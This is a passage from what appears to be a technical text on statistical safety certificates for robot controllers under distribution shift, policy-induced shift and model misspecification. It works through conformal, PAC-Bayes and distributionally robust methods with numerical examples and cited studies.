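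Knowing more about the shift gives a tighter bound. If the root-mean-square change is at most 0.02 kg, the same argument with squared distances adds only (0.02/0.5)², or 0.16 percentage points. If no load changes by more than 0.5 kg, the shift adds nothing.

The stricter test can be hard to carry out. Running each scenario with half a kilogram more and half a kilogram less covers the loads in between only if a policy that passes at both ends also passes at every load between them. With many uncertain quantities, the engineer has to search for the worst condition in each ball or rely on a bound on how quickly the outcome can change with the conditions. A larger r reduces μ/r but makes the test harder to pass.

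*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) obtains a correction of the same form. The method uses recorded trajectories to estimate regions that should contain a system's state at each time step. Its optimization makes the regions small while penalizing trajectories that leave them, and it allows every trajectory to be perturbed by up to R. The bound for deployment adds μ/R to the scenario bound, which is calculated after the design from the number of trajectories that matter for the solution. Because the regions are convex, the method can check the corners of the perturbation box instead of searching for a worst case.

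The bound was tested in five experiments with 1,000 trajectories each, followed by 3,000 trajectories from a shifted distribution. The shift moved the means slightly and increased the standard deviations by about 5%, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was at most 0.0243. The share of trajectories that left the regions stayed below the bound for all three region shapes. This supports the theorem but gives little information about how tight the bound is, because the bound allows for the worst shift of that size and the test used a mild one. At this distance, R = 0.243 adds ten percentage points to the bound and R = 2.43 adds one.

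### Adjusting a conformal threshold

The same corrections apply to conformal prediction, where a threshold on the ranked scores of m calibration rollouts limits how often a new rollout scores worse. With a likelihood-ratio bound M, the engineer replaces δ by δ/M and takes the score at rank

(1 − δ/M)(m + 1), rounded up.

For m = 459 and δ = 1%, the threshold was the fourth-largest score, at rank 456. With M = 2, the rank rises to 458, so the threshold is the second-largest score. Above M = 4.6, the rank exceeds 459, so no recorded score is high enough and the engineer needs more rollouts.

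For a KL limit B, the engineer looks for the level δ′ that a shift of this size could raise to δ at most:

δ ln(δ/δ′) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′)) = B.

With B = 0.02 and δ = 10%, δ′ is about 5%. For δ = 1%, δ′ falls to about 0.05%, and the method needs about 1,900 calibration rollouts. The penalty for low risk levels is the same as in the comparison of the 25 normal distributions.

A Wasserstein limit is easier to use here than in the stricter test if it applies to the scores. If the average change in score is at most μ, the probability of a score worse than the threshold after raising it by r is at most δ + μ/r. The engineer must justify a limit on how much the shift changes the robot's performance, but doesn't have to search for the worst condition in a ball. As before, these limits hold on average over possible calibration sets.

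### A limited shift in PAC-Bayes control

PAC-Bayes control avoids the need for separate test scenarios by bounding the performance of a randomized policy on the same environments that trained it. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, have the engineer choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies before seeing any data. Training then produces a new distribution P, from which the robot draws its policy. With costs between 0 and 1 and confidence 1 − β, the expected cost in new environments is at most

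average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N)],

where N is the number of training environments. The KL term makes the bound larger the further training moves P away from P₀. With 1,000 environments, 50 candidate policies that are equally likely at the start, and β = 1%, the second term is at most eight percentage points. For the final certificate the paper uses a tighter version of the formula.

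Majumdar and colleagues allow for a shift by assuming that the KL divergence between deployment and training environments is at most B. They bound the cost under the training distribution, then use the same inequality as for failure probabilities above to calculate the largest possible cost in deployment given B.

In one example, a wheeled robot steers between cylinders using a depth sensor, and a collision is assigned a cost of 1. Thin cylinders are more common in the training environments, while in the test environments all radii between 0.1 and 1.1 metres are equally likely. The average radius is 0.11 metres larger in the test environments, and the divergence between the two radius distributions is 0.0819. Since all cylinders in an environment have the same radius, this is also the divergence between the distributions of environments. If each of 20 to 40 cylinders had an independently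 drawn radius, the divergence would be 20 to 40 times as large.

| Training environments | Bound on collisions, trained on thin cylinders with shift limit | Actual rate in the test environments | Bound when trained directly on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

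The last column is for different policies, but they collided about as often in the test environments, around 8% of the time. The difference between the two bounds therefore comes mostly from knowing only a limit on the shift, and more training data would not remove it. For a policy that collides in 5.4% of the training environments, roughly the rate for policies trained without the shift limit, B = 0.0819 permits a collision rate of up to about 17% even with unlimited data.

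The likelihood ratio has no finite bound in this example, because the training density falls to zero at the largest radius and the test density does not. The engineer can still use a ratio by setting aside a small set of conditions. If the density ratio is at most M everywhere else, and deployment conditions fall in the set with probability at most η, then

V_deployment ≤ M · V_sampling + η.

Setting aside the top 1% of the range of radii gives η = 1% and M = 3.3. If the violation probability is 1% in training environments, it is then at most 4.3% in the test environments. The KL limit for the same shift is 7.2%.

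### Designing against a set of distributions

All these corrections leave the policy unchanged or, as in PAC-Bayes control, choose it to minimize a corrected bound. Distributionally robust control builds the shift into an optimal control problem. It looks for the controller K with the lowest expected cost J under the worst distribution Q in an ambiguity set, here a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the recorded samples:

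min over K of max over Q of E_Q[J(K, ξ)],

where ξ contains all the disturbances in a scenario. The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but duality turns it into a search for a single number λ:

worst expected cost = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ² + average over samples ξᵢ of max over ξ of [J(K, ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖²] }.

An adversary may move each sample to raise the cost, but incurs a penalty of λ times the squared distance moved. When the cost is the square of a single disturbance, the worst-case expected cost over all distributions within 2-Wasserstein distance ρ of the samples is (s + ρ)², where s is the root mean square of the samples. With s = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the controller has to plan for an expected cost 21% higher than the samples' average.

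*Distributionally robust infinite-horizon control* (Brouillon, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to design linear controllers from recorded disturbance sequences. The problem becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. With a radius of zero and no safety limits, the method gives the usual optimal controller for the sample mean and covariance. With a very large radius and bounded disturbances, it guards against the worst possible disturbance. Safety limits apply to the average of the worst 10% of outcomes under every distribution in the ball, so under any of these distributions the system breaks them at most 10% of the time at each step.

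Brouillon and colleagues designed their controller from 100 samples, allowing for distributions within a squared distance of 0.1 from them. They first tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen distributions at squared distances between 0.02 and 0.12. It performed about as well as a controller designed with no allowance for a shift, and broke the limits only slightly less often. Each disturbance sequence contains 30 numbers, and a random change in 30 dimensions rarely resembles the worst one.

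The second experiment changed the distribution systematically, for example by moving probability between two peaks at 0 and 0.8. The controller without an allowance for shifts now got worse quickly as the distance grew. Both the distributionally robust controller and one designed for the worst possible disturbance stayed within the safety limits. The distributionally robust controller had lower costs for small shifts, but the worst-case design had lower costs near the edge of the ball. An engineer who tests robustness by adding random changes to the scenarios could therefore miss a serious weakness. For the walking robot, a better test is to make all slopes steeper or all loads heavier.

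### The price of robustness

A larger radius covers more distributions but makes the controller more cautious. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, limit what this caution costs. They compare the robust controller with an oracle, the best linear controller for someone who knows the true distribution. If the true distribution lies in the ball, the robust controller's cost exceeds the oracle's by at most the fraction

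2ρ(2s_max + ρ)/v_min,

where s_max is the largest standard deviation of the samples in any direction and v_min is the smallest true variance. If both are 1, this is 4ρ + 2ρ². A radius of 0.01 then costs at most 4%, and a radius of 0.1 at most 42%. At a radius of 1, the limit is 600%. The bound grows linearly with the radius at first and quadratically later.

The proof relies on a quadratic cost and a linear controller. The expected cost then depends on the distribution only through its covariance, and a Wasserstein radius limits how much the covariance can change.

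In their simulations of an unstable system over five steps, the actual excess cost grew at about the predicted rate once the radius passed 0.01. With only 50 or 100 samples, a small radius reduced the cost because it kept the controller from overfitting. With many samples, any increase in the radius made the controller worse. All the samples came from the true distribution, so the simulations measure the performance lost to robustness but not the benefit it would bring under a real shift.

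The number of samples needed to guarantee that a ball of radius ρ around the data contains the true distribution grows as ρ^(−d), where d is the number of uncertain quantities in a scenario. The simulated example has 14, so halving the radius takes about 16,000 (2^14) times as many samples. Martin and Belgioioso call the required number prohibitively large for their example. Their bound on the excess cost still held in the simulations, often with the true distribution outside the ball, which suggests that the sample requirement is much too pessimistic.

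The ball in this theorem allows for the error of estimating a distribution from finitely many samples. To also cover a deployment shift, the engineer has to add the shift's Wasserstein distance to the radius. The ball contains only distributions with mean zero, so a steady wind from one side is outside it at any radius, and the engineer would have to model that wind separately. The theorem bounds an average cost, not the probability of a violation.

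### Choosing the size of the shift

Every correction in this section needs a number that describes deployment, whether M, τ, B, μ or ρ, and data from the sampling distribution cannot provide it. A million more simulated rollouts would give a precise estimate of how the policy performs in the simulator's conditions, but no information about the slopes at the site.

Field data do contain such information, and collecting them may not require the robot, since a surveyor can measure slopes directly. A two-sample test can then check whether field and simulated conditions could come from the same distribution, but passing it is weak evidence that they do. With 100 independent slope measurements, the standard 95% band for the share of slopes below any given angle extends about 14 percentage points on each side of the estimate. Shifts large enough to invalidate a 1% certificate fit easily within that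 band. Narrowing it to one point on each side takes about 18,000 measurements.

Rare conditions are the hardest to detect. Suppose ice covers the ground in 1% of runs at the site, but the simulator never generates ice. With 100 independent field records, there is a 37% chance that none contains ice, in which case the test cannot detect the omission. The likelihood ratio is infinite for icy runs because they have positive probability in deployment and zero probability in the simulator, so no finite M bounds it.

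The engineer can estimate M and η separately, as with the large cylinders. For example, the simulator might draw slopes evenly from ten one-degree intervals, and 500 independent field measurements might put 90 slopes, or 18%, in the most common interval. Because of sampling error, the true share could be as high as about 24%, using limits with a total error probability of 1% across the ten intervals. That is 2.4 times the simulator's 10%, so M = 2.4, provided that slopes within each interval are distributed as in the simulator.

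The test bound also applies to conditions outside the simulator's range. If an observer records 459 independent situations at the site and the simulator could have generated all of them, the probability of a situation it could not have generated is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. If the site otherwise differs only in slope, the robot's corrected bound is 2.4 · 1% + 1%, or 3.4%. Three statements now each have a 1% probability of being wrong, so the combined confidence is 97%.

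To use a Wasserstein radius, the engineer must also choose how to scale each quantity, for example how many degrees of slope count as the same distance as half a kilogram of payload. A different scaling gives a different ball. A sensible scaling makes one unit of each quantity about equally hard for the policy, and finding it takes some experimentation. If a physical tolerance is known, such as a weighing scale that is never off by more than 0.1 kg, it is better to use it directly as a limit on each change, because the stricter test then adds no risk.

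Without field data, the engineer can instead work out how large a shift the certificate tolerates. If the application accepts a failure in 5% of runs, the robot's 459 clean rollouts are enough for any M up to 5. Someone who knows the site can judge whether steep slopes might be five times as common there as in the simulator, and may find that easier than estimating M without data.

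## When the policy itself changes the conditions it meets

The slopes at a site do not depend on how the robot walks, but people there may behave differently if its policy changes. Suppose the walking robot delivers parcels along a busy pavement. It predicts that each pedestrian will keep walking straight ahead and plans a route that stays outside a safety margin around the predicted path. The engineer starts with a cautious margin of 2 metres and records how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. In 90% of runs the deviation is at most 0.45 metres, so the engineer reduces the margin to that distance. The robot now passes closer to people, who step aside or stop, and the predictions get worse. Changing the margin changes the policy and therefore how people move, which in turn changes how large the margin has to be.

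For example, suppose the deviations are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 metres at the 2-metre margin, and each metre taken off the margin adds 0.3 metres to every deviation. At a margin of 0.45 metres, every pedestrian strays by at least 0.465 metres, so the margin fails in every run. The calibration was correct for the old policy, and more data from that policy would give the same value of 0.45 metres.

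The same problem can arise without people, when the margin covers the errors of a dynamics model. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues study two kinds of controller in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026). A barrier controller keeps the system inside a safe region by limiting how fast it approaches the boundary, and a Lyapunov controller steers it towards a target by reducing a measure of distance. Both use a model to predict the effect of each input, and can include a margin for the model's error.

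In one example, the state x must stay above zero. The model predicts that a positive input raises x, but in the real system it lowers x. During calibration, a constant input of −0.3 makes x rise, so every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model error never exceeds 1.34. The engineer uses 1.34 as the error margin in a barrier controller, which then applies a positive input of at least 0.84 to keep x away from zero. This input lowers x instead, and every run leaves the safe region within 1.2 time units. The model error exceeds the margin from the start. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but the engineer would have had no warning from the calibration data.

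### Calibrating, adding the possible change and recalibrating

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues restore the guarantee by changing the policy in rounds. Let r_old be the current margin, and let ε and β mean what they do in a certificate.

1. Run the current policy in n fresh scenarios. Score each run by its largest error, for example the largest distance between a pedestrian and the predicted path.
2. Sort the scores and take the threshold q at rank n(1 − ε + √(ln(1/β)/(2n))), rounded up. With confidence 1 − β, a new run under the current policy exceeds q with probability at most ε.
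3. Find a number κ such that changing the margin from r_old to r changes the score of any run by at most κ|r − r_old|.
4. Choose the smallest new margin r that satisfies r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|.
5. Build the policy with this margin, run it and return to step 1 with new data.

The new margin appears on both sides of the inequality in step 4, so it allows for its own effect on the scores. If q is below the old margin, the solution is

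r = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ).

If the threshold q is above the old margin r_old, the margin has to grow by (q − r_old)/(1 − κ), which requires κ < 1. With κ = 0.8, a threshold 0.1 above the old margin raises the margin by 0.5.

The proof compares pairs of runs that start from the same state, one under each policy. If the old policy's score is at most q, the new policy's score is at most q + κ|r − r_old|, and the new margin is at least that large. The guarantee therefore holds for the new policy before its first run. This is a form of robust conformal prediction in which the policy update is the shift.

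For the pedestrians, q = 0.45, r_old = 2 and κ = 0.3. The new margin is 1.05/1.3, or 0.81 metres, and exactly 90% of pedestrians stay within it. The result depends heavily on κ:

| κ assumed by the engineer (true value 0.3) | New margin | Runs in which the pedestrian stays within it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 m | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 m | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 m | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 m | 90% |
| 0.6 | 1.03 m | 100% |

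If κ is too small, the guarantee is false, and the engineer discovers this only after running the new policy. If κ is too large, the guarantee holds but the margin shrinks more slowly. With κ = 0.6, the margins in the next two rounds are 0.85 and 0.82 metres.

### What the engineer must know to bound the change

For a controller, κ combines how much the margin changes the commands, how much different commands make two runs diverge, and how much the model error differs between the states they reach. Calculating κ requires bounds on how quickly the real system's behaviour changes with state and input, even though that system is unknown. All runs must also stay in a bounded region for every margin considered.

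The proven bound on how far two runs can diverge grows exponentially with their length. If every sensitivity of the system, the model and the policy equals 1 and a run lasts five time units, the bound allows the score to change by up to 44,000 times as much as the commands. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use κ = 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 in their experiments. They list these values as parameters and show no derivation, so the experiments test the update rule but do not establish the guarantee for those systems.

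The margins are certain to settle near a fixed value only if κ is below 1/3 and the sampling errors are small. Each round's guarantee also has a probability β of being false, so with β = 5%, the chance of at least one false guarantee in twenty rounds could be as high as 100%. For 95% confidence in all twenty guarantees together, β can be only 0.25% per round, and the formula in step 2 then requires at least 300 runs per round for ε = 10%.

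### Experiments with barrier and Lyapunov controllers

In the first experiment, a controller balances an inverted pendulum using a learned model. The policy change hardly matters in this system. After ten rounds, the margin was 0.5282 with the allowance for the policy change, 0.5272 with recalibration alone, and 0.5271 with a single calibration at the start. All three controllers were stable in all 100 evaluation runs, while a controller without a margin was stable in only 36.

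It matters more in the second experiment, where a simulated vehicle passes through a maze of 17 round obstacles. Each of the 20 rounds used 200 calibration runs, with ε = 10% and β = 5%. The table gives the results of 500 evaluation runs in the last round.

| Rule | Final margin | Model error within the margin | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each round, no allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
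| Recalibrate each round, with allowance (κ = 0.3) | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Without a margin, only 26.2% of the runs were safe. The two simpler rules missed the 90% target for the model error, but their vehicles never became unsafe, because the error can exceed the margin without causing a collision. The 99.8% is partly due to a cautious threshold. For 200 runs, step 2 selects the third-largest score, although an exact binomial count gives the same guarantee with the thirteenth-largest.

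In the third experiment, a quadcopter flies between columns, and a *larger* margin makes the model less accurate. The quadcopter keeps stopping in front of areas that the margin forbids, and the model ignores the damping that affects such abrupt manoeuvres. A single calibration reduced the margin from 2 to 0.671, which was still so large that the quadcopter got stuck. Repeated updates reduced the margin further, until the quadcopter could fly through the corridor at the required distance from the columns.

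### Pedestrians and drones that react

An earlier paper by the same group, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to other agents' reactions. In its simulation, a car plans 50 steps ahead, assuming that a pedestrian walks at a constant speed, but the pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly as the car gets closer. The method assumes that the first margin is already safe, which an engineer can usually arrange by making it very large.

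With 1,000 runs per round, the margin shrank from its maximum to about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within it in at least the required 90% of runs. When the car recalibrated without an allowance for the policy change, this share dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin settled. If the early rounds take place among real people, the car could hurt someone before the share recovers.

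Another rule kept the allowance but used the first round's threshold throughout. Its margin fell to about 0.54, and again the pedestrian almost never stayed within it. The rule measured the allowance from the previous policy, although the data came from the first one. As successive policies become more similar, this allowance shrinks to zero and the margin approaches the old threshold. An engineer who reuses calibration data must measure the change from the policy that produced the data. In the pavement example, this gives 0.81 metres in every round, while the faulty rule ends at 0.45 metres.

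The car simulation also shows how conservative proven constants can be. If the pedestrian never comes closer than 0.8, the paper's formula gives a κ of at least 38 when the margin restricts the route. With κ = 38, a margin above the threshold shrinks each round by only 1/39 of its gap to the threshold. If the threshold exceeds the old margin, the update has no solution. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative even for moderately long runs. They suggest estimating the sensitivities from the steepest changes observed on a grid of margins. The guarantee then also depends on the estimate being large enough, which lowers the overall confidence.

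In their second experiment, one drone flies among five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 metres after one round and to 1.02 metres after five. Its cumulative reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, more than under any of the other rules, two of which kept a fixed margin of 1.31 metres. No rule led to a collision, but the other drones had been trained to avoid collisions and reacted little to the policy changes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the allowance prevents accidents.

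### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

An engineer who already has a safe policy can limit how much more often a new policy takes each action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this for policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities. If π_safe and π_new are the probabilities under the safe and the new policy, the robot uses

π_b(a) proportional to min(π_new(a), b · π_safe(a)).

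As b increases, the policy moves from almost the safe policy to almost the new one. The engineer estimates the risk for each b by reweighting the losses recorded under the safe policy, then adds a correction for the unknown next case. The engineer raises b until the corrected risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose the robot chooses at the start of each run whether to pass a group of people closely or take a detour. The safe policy passes closely in 5% of runs, and the new policy would do so in 60%. A close pass fails in 10% of cases and a detour in 1%, so the new policy's risk is 6.4%. If the engineer accepts a risk of 4%, the largest b allowed is 4. The close pass then has a weight of 0.2 and the detour 0.4, so the robot passes closely in a third of runs. With 1,000 recorded runs, the correction raises the estimated risk at b = 4 from 4% to about 4.6%, so the engineer has to choose a somewhat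 smaller b.

The method doesn't require knowing how strongly people react to a close pass, because the safe policy's data already contain some close passes and their outcomes. It assumes that the reaction to each action and the distribution of situations in which the robot acts both stay the same. This works when the policy makes a single choice per run, but a policy that acts 50 times a second changes its own later situations. Treating the whole run as one action would multiply the probability ratios of all its steps, as with the pushes in the previous section.

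The guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it only limits the average loss over possible calibration sets. The limit also includes a stability term that depends on how much the chosen b changes when one data point is replaced. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the target limit is 10% and the expected relative change in b is 2%, the average loss is guaranteed to be at most 11.8%. The guarantee also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute after several policy updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments.

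None of those experiments involves a robot. In one, a learner chose training data from three regression datasets while avoiding records marked infeasible. The method kept the violation rate at the chosen limit of 20%, and in some cases the learner predicted better than without the limit. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic optimization task modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of proposals became infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A third experiment, on false claims in medical answers, tested a related method that filters the output instead of changing the policy. These risk limits are far above the 1% in the walking robot's certificate.

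### A design radius that depends on the controller

Robust synthesis can include the policy's influence in the design problem. In the previous section, the ambiguity set had a fixed radius. Here the radius ρ(K) grows with the difference between the candidate controller K and the controller that produced the data:

min over K of max over Q within ρ(K) of the recorded distribution of E_Q[J(K, ξ)].

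With the squared-disturbance cost of the previous section, the worst-case cost is (s + ρ)², where s is the root mean square of the samples and ρ is the largest possible shift in the distribution. Suppose the engineer can change a controller by an amount g between 0 and 1, which reduces s from 1 to 1 − 0.5g on the recorded data but may shift the distribution by up to 0.6g. The worst-case cost is then (1 + 0.1g)², which is lowest when the controller is left unchanged (g = 0). If the shift is at most 0.2g, the worst-case cost is (1 − 0.3g)², which is lowest with the full change (g = 1).

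A fixed radius large enough for every candidate would be 0.6 in the first case. The worst-case cost would then be (1.6 − 0.5g)², which is lowest at g = 1, where it equals 1.21. The engineer would choose the full change, although leaving the controller alone guarantees a cost of 1. A fixed radius is safe here, but it overstates the unchanged controller's worst-case cost by including a shift that this controller would not cause.

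The 2025 car simulation includes a version of this approach. Its implicit solver calculates how much each trial margin changes the planned inputs, instead of using κ, and enlarges the uncertainty set accordingly. Each trial requires solving the whole planning problem again. In the third round, the margin was about 0.80 with the implicit solver and about 0.78 with the explicit formula, but both settled at the same value. The extra computation brought no benefit in that example. The approach still requires a limit on how strongly people react to a change of plan, and because ρ depends on K, a convex design problem can become non-convex.

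### Recalibrating while the robot is in use

Adaptive conformal methods do not require a limit on how people react. They adjust the margin after every run. With a target error rate δ and a step size η, a simple version adds η(1 − δ) to the margin after an error and subtracts ηδ after a run without one. For δ = 10% and η = 0.1 metres, an error widens the margin by 9 centimetres, and a run without an error narrows it by 1 centimetre.

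After T runs, the margin has changed by ηT times the difference between the observed error rate and δ. If the margin starts and ends between 0 and 2 metres, the error rate over 1,000 runs must therefore be within two percentage points of 10%. This holds even if the data are dependent and people react to every update.

But the guarantee covers only the average over time. If one day in ten is a market day, a robot whose margin fails in every run on market days and never on other days still meets the 10% target. The rule also responds to errors only after they happen, and because it narrows the margin after every run without an error, it pushes the error rate toward the target. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore note in their 2026 paper that adaptive methods generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for control. Such methods are suitable when each error does little harm, such as a short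 delay, and only the average harm matters, but not when a single error can injure someone.

### Freezing the policy and testing it again

The simplest procedure is to stop changing the policy and test the final version in fresh, independent scenarios. The test bound then applies without κ, action probabilities or any model of how people react, because the test runs already include people's reactions to this policy. The walking robot's 1% bound again takes 459 runs without a failure. The maze's 10% bound at 95% confidence takes 29.

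In the maze, the controller with the allowance stayed safe in all 500 evaluation runs of the last round. By the test bound, its probability of becoming unsafe is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence, whereas the iterative method guarantees only that it is at most 10%. The test gives the same 0.6% bound for each of the two simpler rules, even though neither reached its target for the model error.

The main disadvantage is that the untested policy has to run. If it hits a pedestrian in 10% of runs, the engineer will find out only when it hits somebody, after about ten runs. The iterative method and conformal policy control give a bound before the new policy's first run, if their assumptions hold. An engineer can use them to keep each change small during development, then freeze the last policy and test it separately.

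Testing in a simulator avoids endangering real pedestrians, but it reproduces the policy's effect only if the simulated pedestrians react like real ones. Recorded pedestrians don't, because their movements are responses to the robot that was there during the recording. If a new policy drove straight at them, they would not step aside, and if it blocked their way, they would walk through the robot. Dummies on a closed test course can't reproduce the effect either, because they don't react at all.

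After each failed test, the engineer has to test the repaired policy on fresh runs and divide β among the attempts, as among candidate policies. Allowing for five attempts at 99% confidence takes 619 failure-free runs per attempt.

The certificate is valid only until the policy next changes, and an automatic adjustment of the margin counts as a change. The certificate can also become invalid while the policy stays fixed. Pedestrians who meet the robot every day may learn that it always gives way and start walking in front of it. Ten robots on one pavement may affect the crowd differently from the single robot in the test. The engineer can include known effects in the test, for example by using ten robots. But habits that people develop over months cannot appear in a one-week test, so the engineer has to repeat the test during operation with newly drawn runs.

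## When no model in the chosen class matches the real system

The corrections for a change of conditions assume that the simulator gives the right outcome for every scenario it can run. A misspecified model breaks this assumption by leaving out a physical effect, such as the foot sinking into sand, or by describing one with too simple an equation. Control engineers call the missing part unmodelled dynamics. Collecting more data for fitting and running more rollouts for testing, the usual responses to uncertainty, do not remove this error.

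### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Suppose one coordinate of a robot's motion follows

x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + u_t + w_t, with f(x) = x + 0.1x³,

where u is the control input and the noise w has a standard deviation of 0.1. The engineer assumes that f is a straight line through the origin and collects data with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. As the data grow, the least-squares slope settles at

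E[x f(x)] / E[x²] = 1 + 0.1 · (1/5)/(1/3) = 1.06.

Between −1 and 1, this line is off by at most 0.04, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. At x = 3 it predicts 3.18, but the true value is 5.7. The next table compares typical 95% intervals for f(3) from the line and from a model that also has a cubic term.

| Samples | Interval from the line | Interval from the cubic model |
|---|---|---|
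| 100 | 3.18 ± 0.10 | 5.7 ± 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.18 ± 0.010 | 5.7 ± 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.18 ± 0.0010 | 5.7 ± 0.033 |

The cubic model contains the true function, but its interval is wide because data between −1 and 1 contain little information about x = 3. The line's interval is narrow only because the engineer assumed the slope is the same everywhere, and more data shrink that interval around the wrong value.

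The same thing happens to scenarios. Suppose the engineer has 10,000 samples and draws 459 slopes from the posterior distribution, which describes the remaining uncertainty about the slope. All 459 will almost certainly lie between 1.053 and 1.067. The engineer chooses the controller u = −0.56x, which halves the state at every step if the slope is 1.06. In each simulated rollout from x = 3, the state quickly returns to near zero. These 459 rollouts without a violation support a violation probability of at most 1%.

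Under this controller, the real system moves from x to 0.44x + 0.1x³, so the state grows whenever it is more than 2.37 from zero. Without noise, a run from x = 3 goes to 4.0, 8.3 and then 60, and noise of this size does not prevent the growth. The real system fails in every run, although the test bound is correct for the simulator. The simulator would need a slope of 1.9 to reproduce the real motion at x = 3, and no number of draws from this posterior will produce that slope.

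The engineer can detect part of the problem in the fitting data. The line's error makes up only 2.2% of the residual variance, so a standard test for a cubic term detects it about a third of the time with 100 samples but almost always with 1,000. No test on these data can detect a nonlinearity that begins beyond x = 1.

A wrong model can still be useful if the engineer fits it over the range where the controller will work. With data spread evenly between −3 and 3, the slope becomes 1.54. This line is off by up to 1.08, much more than the earlier line was over the original range. But the controller that halves the state under this model, u = −1.04x, turns x into −0.04x + 0.1x³ in the real system. Apart from noise, the state shrinks from every starting point between −3 and 3.

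### Why the posterior narrows around a wrong model

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain this behaviour by writing Bayes' rule as an optimization problem. For n independent observations, the posterior is the distribution Q over parameters θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ E_Q[−log p_θ(x_i)] + KL(Q‖Π)/n.

Here p_θ(x_i) is the probability density that the model with parameter θ gives to observation i, and Π is the prior. The first term measures how badly the models fit, on average over Q. The second keeps Q close to the prior, but its weight falls as 1/n. With enough data only the first term matters, and the Q that minimizes it puts all its weight on the parameter that fits best, even if that parameter fits poorly.

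The mismatch matters when a parameter varies between real systems but the model treats it as fixed. Suppose half of a fleet of robots have strong motors and half have weak ones, and the engineer fits a single motor strength to the pooled data. The posterior concentrates on an intermediate strength, so the simulated robots all have motors of about that strength, although no real robot does.

McLatchie and colleagues propose a posterior that scores the average prediction instead of averaging the scores. With the logarithmic score, the first term becomes

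(1/n) Σ −log E_Q[p_θ(x_i)].

A spread-out Q can now do better than any single parameter. In one of the paper's examples, a regression coefficient is +2 or −2 with equal probability. An ordinary least-squares fit tends to zero, which the coefficient never equals, while the new posterior can put half its weight on each real value. For the fleet, each observation would have to be a whole run, because a robot's motor doesn't change between time steps.

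If some mixture of models reproduces the true distribution, the new posterior's predictions converge to it, with an error of order log(n)/√n under the paper's conditions. The predictions are also calibrated in the limit, so events with a predicted probability of 90% happen 90% of the time. If no mixture reproduces the true distribution, the predictions are still better than the usual posterior's by the same score once n is large enough, but they are generally not calibrated.

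The method cannot correct the error from fitting a line to a curve. A rough calculation, assuming unlimited data, gives its slopes a standard deviation of about 0.024 and an interval of 3.18 ± 0.14 at x = 3. This is much wider than the ordinary posterior's interval but still far below 5.7. The spread is small because it reflects how badly the line fits the recorded data, and the line fits those data quite well.

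### How a shift multiplies the model error

The shift from the range −1 to 1 to x = 3 is so extreme that no finite likelihood-ratio bound M exists. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies the milder case in which M is finite. The true function stays the same, and some model in the class is within e of it everywhere, so that model's mean squared error is at most e² under any distribution. However, the paper proves that even with unlimited data, the mean squared error of least squares in deployment can come arbitrarily close to M·e².

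Their proof uses a class of only two models. With e = 0.04 and M = 25, it works as follows:

- The first model is off by 0.04 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0016 under any distribution.
- The second model is exact in 96% of training conditions and off by just under 0.2 in the remaining 4%. Its mean squared error in training is just under 0.04 · 0.2² = 0.0016.
- Least squares therefore chooses the second model. If deployment consists only of the 4%, which are then 25 times as common as in training, the error rises to almost 0.04.

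Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. Finite data add a second error, proportional to M times the logarithm of the number of models, divided by n. More data shrink this second error toward zero but do not reduce the error from misspecification.

The amplification is often smaller than in this worst case. If deployment inputs all fall between 0.9 and 1, M is 20, but the mean squared error of the line from the previous example rises only about fourfold. A straight line cannot confine its error to a small region, but a neural network has more freedom to do so, and the training error alone would not reveal it.

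An engineer who knows the deployment distribution can weight each training point by its likelihood ratio. In the example with two models, the 4% then count 25 times as much, and least squares chooses the first model. Amortila and colleagues also give a method that needs no knowledge of the deployment distribution. Their *disagreement-based regression* compares models in pairs and counts only the points where the two predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It chooses the model f that minimizes

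max over g of (1/n) Σ 1{|f(x_i) − g(x_i)| ≥ τ} · [(f(x_i) − y_i)² − (g(x_i) − y_i)²].

With τ = 3e = 0.12, the two models in the example differ by that much only in the 4% of conditions where the second is bad. The method ignores the second model's slight advantage elsewhere, so it chooses the first.

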